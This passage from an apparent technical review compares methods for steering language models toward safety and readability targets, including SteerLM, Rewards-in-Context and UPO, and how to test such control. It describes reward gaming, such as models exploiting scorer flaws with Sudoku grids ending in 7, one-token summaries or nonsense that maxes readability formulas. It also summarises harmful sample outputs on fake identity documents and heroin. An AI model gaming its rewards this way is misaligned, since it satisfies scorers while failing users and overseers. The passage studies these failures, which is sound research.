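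MCDPO did not remove every trade-off. Its win rate for fit with the prompt was 57.6%, below DPO's 60.4%. Beauty was easier to learn and tended to dominate, so the researchers randomly replaced entries in the list with ties during training. Without this step, the win rate for fit with the prompt dropped to about 49%. The method is also limited by its automatic scorers, since a wrong score produces a wrong entry. None of the measures covered safety.

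When two responses are compared on reading level, a win means only that one is easier to read than the other, so a response at grade 12 wins against one at grade 14. A developer who needs text for ten-year-olds would still have to specify a grade.

The table's last row suggests an easier experiment on ConDPO's data. Removing the conflicting pairs greatly improved DPO, although in the image data this meant discarding 82% of all pairs. In ConDPO's data, between 23.7% and 45.9% of pairs have a chosen response that is neither less safe nor less readable than the rejected one, depending on how far the two kinds of conflict overlap. Training ConDPO on those pairs alone would show whether the conflicts were to blame. The experiment would also need an ordinary DPO model trained on the same pairs for comparison, because the filtering might lower toxicity and reading level even without conditioning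 on a target reward.

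## Does a separate target for each objective give better control?

A model with a separate target score for each quality in its prompt can become more or less toxic on request, even when it trains largely on the same data as ConDPO. Two labels would also separate difficult text from slightly rude text, which ConDPO's single label mixed up. But the control is imprecise, and a prompt can contain a combination of target scores that no response meets. Some researchers therefore put preference weights in the prompt instead, so the model only has to find the best available compromise.

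### Seven scores in one prompt

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) conditioned a model on seven scores at once. They started from the OpenAssistant responses, which volunteers had rated for quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness, and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. One model learned to predict these scores from the text and then labelled all the training data, including the Anthropic HH conversations, which have no such ratings. Through conditional SFT, a second model, with 43 billion parameters, learned to imitate every response, good or bad, with its seven scores in the prompt. Finally, the second model wrote new responses with quality set to 9, the first model scored them, and the second trained on them with those scores.

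The labels improved general quality. GPT-4 rated answers to 80 varied questions, and the model's total score was 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's after training without labels and 96.2% after training with the volunteers' ratings. Replacing those ratings with predicted ones later raised the figure from 98.1% to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think the predicted ratings worked better because volunteers apply different standards, which the prediction model evens out.

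The toxicity test used the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had provoked an AI system into highly inappropriate replies. It varied only the toxicity target and scored the responses with the Perspective API.

| Toxicity requested | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Asking for a toxicity of 0 instead of 9 lowered average toxicity by 39%. The requested number affects whether toxicity rises or falls more than it sets the exact level, because asking for the maximum still produced an average of only 0.104. Very toxic responses are probably rare in the training data, so the model had few examples to learn from. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 on the same messages, about the same as the model when asked for 0. The test did not include the same model without labels, so it is unclear whether asking for zero toxicity is any better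 than not asking.

The result still matters for ConDPO, because two of ConDPO's three data sources were OpenAssistant and Anthropic HH. Those collections must have contained enough unsafe responses for a model to learn something from a toxicity label. But unlike ConDPO, SteerLM had a separate number for toxicity, used an imitation loss, made five passes through the data instead of one, and trained a model more than three times as large. Any of these differences could explain why the number had an effect.

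The same control lets a user ask for abusive text. Dong and colleagues see uses for this, such as unpleasant characters in games, and suggest that developers let most users set only some of the attributes.

Later work kept the method and changed the labels and the loss. *HelpSteer* (2023) trained a 70-billion-parameter model with nine predicted labels on a scale from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original loss only compares the model with recorded responses, so nothing in training checks that the model's own responses have the requested scores. Its proposed remedy, SteerLM 2.0, has the original SteerLM model write several responses to a prompt and uses a reward model to estimate each one's chance of having the requested attributes. It then trains a new model towards the ideal conditional distribution given by Bayes' rule, which the original method has to learn indirectly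 from labelled examples.

Implementation also seems to matter a lot. Abadal Lloret and colleagues built their own version of SteerLM for dialogue. It moved far from the SFT model and had very high perplexity, a sign of poor fluency. Their model with worded labels had about the same perplexity as a DPO model. Their version of SteerLM obtained its training data differently from the original, so the poor result may not be due to the SteerLM method itself.

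### When no response has all the requested scores

Suppose a user asks how many painkillers they can take in a day. A developer scores four possible answers from 0 to 1 for readability and for safety, which includes warning the user about the dangers. The scores are invented for this example.

| Answer | Safety | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A: the full leaflet with every warning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B: the dose and the main warnings in plain words | 0.8 | 0.7 |
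| C: the dose and one short warning | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D: the dose alone | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All four answers are on the Pareto front, since a gain in one score always lowers the other. The developer then asks for 1.0 on both. No answer has both scores, so the model's output depends on how the network combines the two labels.

If the network treats the two labels as separate pieces of evidence, "safety 1.0" points to A and "readability 1.0" points to D, so the user gets either the unreadable leaflet or the dangerous one-liner, never the sensible compromise. If it has learned that similar labels go with similar texts, it may write B, whose scores are closest to the request (a distance of 0.36, against 0.54 for C and 0.80 for A and D). It might also follow whichever label was easier to learn and ignore the other, or write something unlike any response it has seen.

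A composite reward has the same problem, because ConDPO's single target of 1.0 specified almost the same corner. With separate targets, the developer can at least see the conflict and ask for 0.8 and 0.7 instead. The training data contain responses with those labels, and the model can imitate them. But the front differs from prompt to prompt. An answer to "What is the capital of France?" can easily score 1.0 on both objectives, so asking for 0.8 and 0.7 would make it needlessly worse.

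### From preference weights to targets

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) converted a user's stated preference weights into target scores. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the Anthropic HH data, again with a plain imitation loss, and used separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They standardized each score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then wrote it into the prompt to one decimal place. Standardizing gives every quality a similar range of labels, which ConDPO's composite reward does not.

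Most training responses had middling scores, and few were near the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues therefore added an online stage, in which the model answers 20,000 training prompts with every reward's target set to its maximum except one, which is set at random. The reward models score the answers, and those that reach the 70th percentile on at least one reward join the training data, labelled with their actual scores.

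The conversion from weights to targets has the form

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + (r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})\,z_i$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of reward $i$, and $z_i$ depends on its weight $w_i$. The simplest choice is $z_i = w_i$. Yang and colleagues derive others by assuming a shape for the trade-off, governed by a number $p$. With $p = 2$ the attainable combinations fill a quarter circle, and $z_i = w_i / \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. For $p = \infty$ they use $z_i = \min(1, N w_i)$, where $N$ is the number of rewards. In the painkiller example, where both scores run from 0.2 to 1.0, equal weights give the following targets.

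| Conversion | Target for safety and readability | Where the target lies |
|---|---|---|
| $z_i = w_i$ | 0.60 and 0.60 | Below the front, since B is better on both |
| $p = 2$ | 0.77 and 0.77 | Slightly beyond the front, close to B |
| $p = \infty$ | 1.00 and 1.00 | The corner that no answer reaches |

The quarter circle happens to fit this example well. The conversion assumes a shape for the front without checking which combinations exist, so it brings the request near the front only if that shape is about right.

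In the experiments, the simple conversion did worst, and the other two were almost equally good. Yang and colleagues chose $p = \infty$ as their default because it is simpler, so with equal weights their model receives the unreachable request. The request was also extreme, because they set the maximum at about 4 standard deviations above average. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, only about one response in a billion would reach that on both. An unreachable request is therefore less harmful than the theory suggests, at least for this model. The online stage probably helped, but the model traced a good front even without it, so the network must have generalized sensibly from the labels it had seen.

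Sample responses show how the model compromised. One user wanted to get a job as a bank teller under a false identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model recommended getting a fake driver's licence, social security card and birth certificate. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about applying for a job and proving one's identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question. That reply roughly matched the prompt, which specified maximum harmlessness and minimum helpfulness because the conversion gives a weight of zero the lowest possible target.

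Yang and colleagues report harmlessness as average reward-model scores, plotted against helpfulness for different weights. Their model's curve lay outside those of two reinforcement learning baselines. One baseline trains a separate model for every set of weights, while the other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights. Yang and colleagues' model took 153 GPU hours to train with two online rounds, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for five separate models. The curves show that changing the target changes the harmlessness score, but that score can't be converted into a share of harmful responses.

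*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) also writes a condition for each objective into the prompt, and it uses DPO as well as imitation. Its first stage is conditional SFT. The paper explains the need for it by writing an ordinary model's output as a mixture,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} \pi(y \mid c, x)\,\pi(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ is a combination of conditions. If half the training responses are cautious and half are blunt, ordinary SFT learns to be cautious half the time. Conditioning separates the two habits, so that a user can pick one. The second stage extends DPO with the same conditions. ConDPO's description includes no equivalent of the first stage.

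### Weights leave the level to the model

The other family of methods gives the model a weight for each objective. Every request is then reachable, because for any weights some response has the highest weighted sum.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness before the user's message. The model produces two responses, reward models score both on each objective, and the response with the higher weighted sum is treated as preferred. Training uses the usual DPO loss. Suppose the model writes A and B in response to the painkiller question. With a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, A wins by 0.92 to 0.79. With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.60. As with relabelling, the same pair can train the model in opposite directions depending on the weights in the prompt.

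Gupta and colleagues' method comes closest to a working version of ConDPO with a measure of harmlessness. Their results show that the DPO loss can teach a model to follow numbers in its prompt if the numbers also determine which response is preferred. In ConDPO, annotators had already chosen the preferred response. Gupta and colleagues also used fresh responses throughout training, which ConDPO did not.

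One study compared its own weight-conditioned method with Rewards-in-Context, using the same PaLM 2 models and similar amounts of computing. Across eleven sets of weights, the weight-conditioned model had the better curve of average helpfulness against average harmlessness at both model sizes, and a large language model acting as judge also favoured it. Rewards-in-Context was competitive but soon stopped improving with more training. However, the methods differ in their loss as well as in whether the prompt contains weights or scores, so the comparison doesn't show that weights are better. Rewards-in-Context may have fallen behind because it learns by imitation and had no better responses left to copy.

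Two specialist models, each trained on one reward with online DPO, outscored the steerable model at the extremes, with the highest scores for harmlessness alone and for helpfulness alone. But averaging the specialists' parameters gave worse compromises than the steerable model did, because each specialist did badly on the reward it hadn't trained on.

As Gupta and colleagues briefly describe it, Directional Preference Alignment combines weights in the prompt with repeated rounds of SFT on responses selected by reward models. The weights specify the proportions between the rewards but not their levels, so a user can ask for "mostly safety, some readability" but not for a "grade 5" reading level.

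The main limitation of weights for reading level is that a developer can't know in advance which weight will produce the grade they need. For a textbook for ten-year-olds, the developer would have to try several weights, measure the grade each one produces, and repeat this whenever the model changes. Weights also can't select every useful compromise. In the painkiller example, D has the highest weighted sum when safety's weight is below one third, A when it is above about 0.71, and B in between. No choice of weights selects C, although no other answer beats it on both scores. A developer who wants C can ask for it by specifying its scores.

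### In the prompt or in the parameters?

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, build the weights into the network. They keep a separate copy of some parameters for each reward and combine the copies before generating:

$$\theta(w) = (1-b)\sum_i w_i\,\theta^{(i)} + b\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\theta^{(i)}$ is the copy for reward $i$, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the reference model, and $b$ controls how close the result stays to that model. At every training step, the method samples different weights and uses reinforcement learning to raise the weighted reward minus a KL penalty. Rewarded Soups instead trains the copies separately and combines them only afterwards.

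In the tests, putting the weights in the prompt produced good responses, but they clustered around a few trade-offs. Mixing parameters spread the responses more evenly. Copying only the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, worked nearly as well as copying everything and took about a fifth of the extra memory. The tests covered summaries, with rewards for factual consistency, overlap with a reference summary and general quality. They did not measure harmlessness, and most used a model with only 220 million parameters.

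Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also found conditioning through parameters more reliable than through prompts, in their case for safety. They condition the model on a risk level $\alpha$, which sets the share of its worst responses that count toward the objective. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the objective is the average score of the worst 5% of responses.

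This condition suits toxicity, which is usually rare but can be severe. Suppose one model writes 20 responses, 19 with a safety score of 1.0 and one with 0.2, while another model always scores 0.95. The first has the better average (0.96), so both a composite reward and ordinary preference weights would favour it. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the first model scores 0.2 and the second still scores 0.95, so the second is better. Liu and colleagues report that one conditioned model came close to matching the performance of separate models trained for each risk level. Their main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, and they also tested models with up to 8 billion.

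In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) disagree that prompts are the weak point and argue that earlier prompt-conditioned models were trained on the wrong reward weights. Their own model takes a plain instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and is trained with reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. When they sampled mostly balanced weights, the model learned the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well but collapsed on the trade-off between humour and helpfulness. Sampling mostly extreme weights restored the second trade-off. Gupta and colleagues had also needed different sampling for dialogue and for summaries.

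No one knows the right mixture before training, so Lee and colleagues adjust it during training. A second process keeps shifting the practice weights towards those for which the model's weighted reward is currently lowest. They report the best front on most of their tasks, which included two safety-related datasets, after 8.95 GPU hours of training, less than half the time of the fastest alternative. A possible drawback is that a low weighted reward does not prove that more training would help. With balanced weights on two conflicting objectives, even the best response may score poorly, so the process could keep training on weights where the model can't improve.

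This makes it too early to rule out prompts. The evidence for parameters comes mostly from small models, which may be worse at interpreting numbers in text, and poor sampling of weights could explain some of the clustering that Wang and colleagues saw.

### Should the weights also be targets?

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use the same numbers as weights and as targets. The preference vector $p$ goes into the prompt, its entries sum to 1, and training maximizes

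$$c_1\; p \cdot J \;-\; c_2 \max\!\big(0,\; \text{MSE}(\bar R, p) - \phi\big)$$

where $J$ lists the reinforcement learning objectives for the separate rewards and $\bar R$ lists the average rewards the model earns. The first term is the usual weighted sum. The second is a penalty when the mean squared error (MSE) between the earned rewards and the preference vector exceeds a tolerance $\phi$. The program recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ as training goes on, so that neither term blocks the other.

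He and colleagues motivate the penalty with a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood. Models trained on weighted sums alone did almost only one of the two, whatever the weights. This is expected if an hour of fishing and an hour of gathering earn about the same, since a weight of 0.6 on fish then makes fishing all day the best plan. With the penalty, a single model divided its time roughly as the preference vector specified. For language models, they report better control and a better Pareto front than Rewards-in-Context, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one GPU.

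The penalty could reduce quality in some cases. With equal preferences, it pulls the average rewards towards 0.5 and 0.5. If a model's typical answers scored 0.8 for safety and 0.7 for readability, like B, the penalty would push both scores down, and only the first term would counteract it. How often this happens depends on the scale of the rewards. A target that also acts as a ceiling is hard to justify for safety, where more is always better. It is easier to justify for reading level, because a text for adults can be too simple as well as too hard.

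### Reading level appears only alongside length

The harmlessness experiments above pair harmlessness with helpfulness or humour, or, in SteerLM's case, change only the toxicity number. None pairs it with reading level. The closest test is an additional experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a model on Reddit summaries, with the Flesch–Kincaid grade as one reward and the number of characters as the other. Both rewards favoured higher values, so training pushed the model towards longer text that was harder to read.

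Setting separate targets for the two scores did not work well, and the trained model produced no clear Pareto front. The scores had a correlation of 0.35 in the training data because longer summaries tended to be harder to read. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned this correlation, concentrated on one score and ignored the other. They saw the same result with two reward models for general quality that mostly agreed with each other.

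Safety and readability might also be correlated, if short answers tend to score better on both. A model could then satisfy both labels fairly well just by being brief. It would have more trouble when the two conflict, as they do in the painkiller question, where the safer answer needs more explanation.

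## How can one tell whether the target controls the output?

A target reward is useful only if the model's outputs earn roughly the score in the prompt and if that score reflects how safe and readable the text is. Either condition can fail alone, since outputs might not follow the target even when the score is a good measure, or they might match every target on a scale that gives nonsense the highest score. ConDPO missed its target of 1.0, but a test with one target can't show why.

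### Ask for several scores on the same prompts

The most direct test is to change only the target. Researchers would generate responses to the same prompts with a low, a middle and a high target, and with no target. They would then plot the average score achieved against the score requested, with a separate curve for each objective. The prompts have to stay the same because some questions get simple or polite answers whatever the target is.

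The invented figures below show average readability rewards for five models.

| Model | No target | Target 0 | Target 0.5 | Target 1.0 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The number has no effect |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Having a number matters, but its value doesn't |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | The direction is right, but control is weak |
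| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | The model has learned the lower labels but not the top one |
| E | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | The target controls the output |

Badrinath and colleagues tested ConDPO only with a target of 1.0, so it could resemble model A or model D. Fixing model A requires a different training method, while model D may only need more examples with the top label or a slightly lower target.

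ConDPO's scale makes it hard to choose test targets. Every completely clean response had a label between 0.95 and 1.00, so targets of 0.95, 0.97 and 1.00 would test whether the target controls reading level. A target of about 0.15 would test whether the model had learned to connect low numbers with abuse. Targets in the middle of the scale would be less informative, because few training responses had labels in that range.

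Leaving the target out also needs some preparation. ConDPO had a number in every training prompt, so the model might produce odd text without one simply because the prompt is unfamiliar. Developers could omit the number from some training prompts. They could also train a second model on the same data with the scores shuffled among the responses, so that its prompts look the same but the numbers are unrelated to the responses. A clear difference between the two models would show that the first had learned something from the real scores.

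For toxicity, the curve should show an absolute rate, such as the share of responses whose toxicity exceeds a fixed threshold. ConDPO's evaluation gave only the relative violation rate. Detecting small changes also requires many samples. If a high target cut the share of toxic responses from 4% to 2%, one response to each of 512 prompts would give about 10 toxic responses instead of 20, a difference that could still be due to chance. Sampling several responses per prompt would make the estimate more reliable.

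Finally, the test needs two scorers. The one that labelled the training data shows whether the model learned the labels, while one not used in training shows whether the improvement extends beyond the first scorer's quirks. ConDPO's evaluation lacked the second scorer. The same problem affected a comparison of ways to make text more positive in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), where Quark and PPO did very well but had both been trained with the classifier used to evaluate them.

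Dong and colleagues' toxicity test of SteerLM came close to this design. It used four targets, the same messages for each and a separate scorer, but it had no condition without a target. The results resembled model C's.

Deng and Raffel also varied the strength of control, though without a target. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a small reward model to predict a reward $\rho$ for each of the likeliest next tokens. It then samples from

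$$\text{softmax}(z + \beta\rho)$$

where $z$ holds the language model's own scores for those tokens. A larger $\beta$ steers harder towards high rewards, but it doesn't specify a level to reach. A faster version of the method comes from Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. Both papers plot toxicity against perplexity as $\beta$ changes. A target sweep should measure fluency too, because a model can lower its toxicity by writing text that makes no sense.

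### Full marks for nonsense

The Flesch–Kincaid formula computes the reading grade as

$$g = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Take the text "Dog bad run. Cat sit no." It has six words, two sentences and six syllables, so

$$g = 0.39 \times 3 + 11.8 \times 1 - 15.59 = -2.62$$

The readability reward is already at its maximum at grade 4, so this text gets the full 1. If the toxicity classifier detects no toxicity, the composite reward is also 1.00, the target in the ConDPO prompts. Badrinath and colleagues used a consensus of several formulas, not just this one, but other formulas would also give the text full reward. The Automated Readability Index, which counts letters instead of syllables, puts it at about grade −6.6.

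Word order has no effect on the grade formula, so shuffling the words within every sentence of a textbook would leave its grade unchanged. Putting a full stop in the middle of every 20-word sentence would lower the grade by 3.9, even if the halves no longer made sense. A model that learned to do this would produce an excellent curve in a target sweep. A comprehension test with readers of the intended age would reveal the problem, but another grade formula probably would not.

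Simple rules for judging clarity have the same weakness. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) gave a maths solution full marks for clarity if it had a marked final answer and some sign of steps, such as two numbered items or the words "first" and "then". They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward alone. Its clarity score rose from 0.03 to 0.95, but only 13% of its final answers were correct, compared with 54% for a model trained on accuracy. Its solutions also averaged about 1,020 tokens, twice as long as the other model's.

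### Harmful advice in polite words

A harmful answer can be polite, as the advice on breaking a Ferris wheel showed. Badrinath and colleagues print two answers from LLaMA-13B after training with KTO. When a user wanted to demean someone's appearance, the model suggested lines such as "You are so ugly." When another asked how to take heroin, it listed several methods and explained how people usually buy it. A toxicity classifier should catch the insult but might miss the heroin answer, which contains no rude words.

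A high harmlessness score can show little about whether the target controls the output, because the model may have scored just as high before it was trained on the target. Lu and Jiang found that toxic-bert, the classifier used for ConDPO, rated an instruction-tuned model's responses 0.999 for harmlessness before their own training began. Troshin and colleagues also warn that a text with a very low toxicity score isn't necessarily safe.

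A target trained on toxicity scores might well reduce abusive language without changing how often the model helps with harmful requests. A safety sweep therefore needs to measure at least both of these rates. To measure how often the model helps with harmful requests, a human or a suitable judge model has to read each request together with the response.

### High scores also select for errors

Even a good scorer makes mistakes, and asking for a high score makes them more common in the output. Suppose the measured score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the scorer's error. $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a model produces responses with a score of exactly 3, what is their average quality?

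The answer is 1.5. Quality and error have the same distribution and add up to 3, so on average each contributes half. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If errors vary twice as much as quality, a score of 3 implies an average quality of only 0.6.

This happens even if the model has learned the labels perfectly. If the original scorer rated the responses, the model's curve in a target sweep would match the targets exactly. A second scorer with independent errors would give the same responses an average of 1.5 and reveal the gap. But two classifiers trained on similar comments may share many mistakes, so both can give the same wrong score.

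Quality keeps rising with the target in this example, but it may not if very large scoring errors are more common than very good responses. For example, a scorer might be exact except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one response in 1,000, whatever its quality.

| Minimum score requested | Average quality without glitches | Average quality with glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.89 |
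| 4 | 4.23 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 0.00 |

Only about three responses in ten million deserve a score of 5, so nearly all the responses that receive a 5 are average ones scored too high by mistake. Raising the target beyond about 3 makes the output worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. The name refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The theorem concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare only slowly. If quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

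$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the minimum score $t$ grows, average quality falls back to what it would have been without a target. In the glitch example, quality would recover for targets well above 10, because a response would need both the glitch and high quality to reach them. With a true heavy tail, quality does not recover, because a still larger error is always more likely than a response that good.

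Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent of quality and have a light enough tail, as in the normal distribution, average quality rises without limit as $t$ grows, provided quality itself has no upper limit. In their tests, the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, although one result was ambiguous.

Independence is the weaker assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a scorer is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large, unbiased errors on middling ones (quality between −1 and 1). The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses. Kwa and colleagues give the average quality of these responses in the limit as 0. I calculate 1 from their definitions, but either way, raising the target eventually stops improving the responses.

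ConDPO's composite reward can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward can prevent the catastrophic case. But with this limit, "Dog bad run. Cat sit no." gets the same label as an excellent answer for ten-year-olds.

### Does imitation exploit the scorer's mistakes?

How often such nonsense appears in the output depends on the training method. If a model imitates its labelled data perfectly, Bayes' rule limits how common any flaw can become:

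$$P(\text{flaw} \mid R = r) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(R = r)}$$

Suppose 0.1% of training responses are nonsense and 2% have the top label. Then at most 5% of responses to a request for the top label will be nonsense. The limit is looser for rarer labels, which is another reason to avoid targets that few training responses reach.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the model can find a flaw and repeat it. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) collected early examples. ("Conditional" here means that the text depends on an input, such as a sentence to translate.) In the clearest example, models completed Sudoku grids and a classifier judged whether each grid was valid. The classifier learned from a million labelled grids, including 500 invalid ones wrongly marked as valid. Those 500 were the only grids that ended in a 7.

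The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data. After reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in a 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained to imitate the grids marked as valid, including the 500 wrong ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time, close to the rate for conditional SFT with the good label. The same labelling errors harmed this model far less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

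Pang and colleagues found similar behaviour in ordinary text:

- A translation model learned to put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its sampled translations, because annotators had almost never marked one as an error.
- A summarizer rewarded for faithfulness to its sources wrote summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. The scorer had never seen a summary shorter than seven tokens.
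- Long translations became more repetitive as their scores rose. The scorer rated very repetitive ones slightly higher than the others (42.7 against 42.3), having seen almost none in training.

Methods that alternate between imitation and fresh sampling fall in between. Quark trains its best token on the top fifth of its pool of samples. A flaw that always earns a top score is five times as common in that fifth as in the whole pool. If each new pool contained only the latest samples, a flaw that began in 0.1% of samples would appear in 0.5% after one round and 62.5% after four. Quark keeps its old samples and applies a KL penalty, so growth should be slower, but the flaw could still become more common with each round.

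ConDPO generates no new responses during training, so it can't find flaws this way. But its loss compares responses, so the limit for perfect imitation doesn't apply to it. With any of these methods, reading a sample of responses at every target takes little effort and can reveal obvious problems, such as ellipses in three quarters of the translations.

### When the scorer changes

Another problem is that the owners of commercial scorers update them. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with the Perspective API in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. Of the roughly 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 still did.

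Such changes can reorder published results. When HELM, a public benchmark of 37 language models, was about six months old, re-scoring changed 13 models' toxicity rates and 24 models' ranks, moving one model from 35th place to 23rd. The average worst-case score for one method of reducing toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the drop.

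Anyone running a target sweep should therefore score the responses to all targets at the same time and with the same version of the scorer. Otherwise a scorer update could look like an effect of the target. The training labels also come from a particular version. If a model learned from old labels what a toxicity of 0.3 looks like, a newer version might give the same text 0.2, and the scores would miss the targets even though the model had learned them perfectly.

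Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, so that others can score them again. Deng and Raffel re-scored all their toxicity baselines for this reason. Troshin and colleagues re-scored the main baselines. They also repeated the comparison with a classifier whose parameters are public and got the same relative results. Researchers can keep using the same version of a classifier if its parameters are public, but that version will keep making the same mistakes.

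## What lowers toxicity and reading level when conditioning does not?

Badrinath and colleagues trained the model to imitate high-scoring responses more strongly than low-scoring ones, which made its text safer and simpler. They used the same data with which ConDPO had failed. Most of the readability gain only reversed damage from preference training, but the safety gain went further. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and steers its word choice as it generates text. This reduces toxicity sharply, but its developers haven't tested it on reading level.

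### Imitate the better responses more strongly

Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) adds an imitation term to an ordinary preference objective. The preference part can be DPO or, by default, KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable and doesn't need pairs. Training maximizes

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(R(x,y)-V(x)\big)\Big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

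where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference objective, $\gamma = 0.5$ sets the importance of imitation, and $R$ is the composite reward. $V(x)$ is roughly the reward to expect for a response to the prompt $x$, which a small network attached to the language model learns to predict. The exponential is the weight on each response. With $\alpha/\beta = 5$, the value that Badrinath and colleagues use in their own calculations, and an expected reward of 0.95, the weights are as follows.

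| Response | Composite reward | Weight in the imitation term |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, grade 4 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Clean, grade 9 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Abusive, grade 4 | 0.145 | 0.02 |

The annotators' choice doesn't affect these weights. In the conflicting pair from ConDPO's data, annotators chose the clean response at grade 9 and rejected the one at grade 4. The preference part of UPO still favours the grade-9 response, but the imitation term raises the likelihood of both and gives the grade-4 response 28% more weight. MODPO could never raise the likelihood of a rejected response. UPO doesn't remove the disagreement between annotators and developer, but it lets the developer's preference influence training, so the result is a compromise between the two.

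UPO weights each response's loss by an exponential factor, the same one that the ideal RLHF solution applies to the reference model when the auxiliary reward is the only reward. Sampling from the reference model would be slow, so UPO treats the recorded responses as if that model had written them. Like conditional SFT, UPO re-weights existing text, but it applies the score directly to the loss, so the model doesn't have to learn what a number in its prompt means.

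### Results on the same prompts

The table shows relative violation rates on the most unsafe 10% of prompts and average readability rewards on all prompts. The five models are the two LLaMA models and three smaller Pythia models.

| Method | Violations, LLaMA-13B | Violations, five models | Readability, LLaMA-13B | Readability, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.9% | 36.2% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
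| DPO | 50.2% | 50.2% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| KTO | 44.7% | 45.7% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| MODPO | 46.8% | 46.8% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| A-LOL | 79.1% | 67.7% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Offline PPO | 30.1% | 36.6% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary rewards | 28.0% | 37.1% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| UPO | 23.8% | 28.2% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

UPO's average readability reward was 0.20 higher than DPO's, but SFT alone was 0.18 higher than DPO, and the 0.02 difference between UPO and SFT is within the margin of error. Average grade levels show the same pattern, at 7.5 for UPO, 7.6 for SFT and 8.7 for DPO. A developer who cared only about reading level could have used SFT without preference training and got nearly the same result.

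UPO did more for safety. Its violation rate was 22 points lower than DPO's, but DPO's was 14 points higher than SFT's, so UPO improved on SFT by 8 points. Across all 512 prompts, the improvement on SFT was smaller, at half a point. UPO's rate was 2.2%, compared with 2.7% for SFT and 2.4% for offline PPO with auxiliary rewards. UPO also had the highest average win rate with GPT-4 as the judge (32.3%, compared with 29.4% for SFT and 22.4% for DPO).

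The gap seems wider for responses that are much more toxic than the chosen one. Badrinath and colleagues repeated the count for LLaMA-7B on the most unsafe 20% of prompts (about 100), with a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.001. UPO had 64% fewer violations than DPO for toxicity, 70% fewer for insults and 75% fewer for threats. With so few prompts, some of these percentages may depend on a handful of responses, since a drop from four threats to one would be a 75% reduction.

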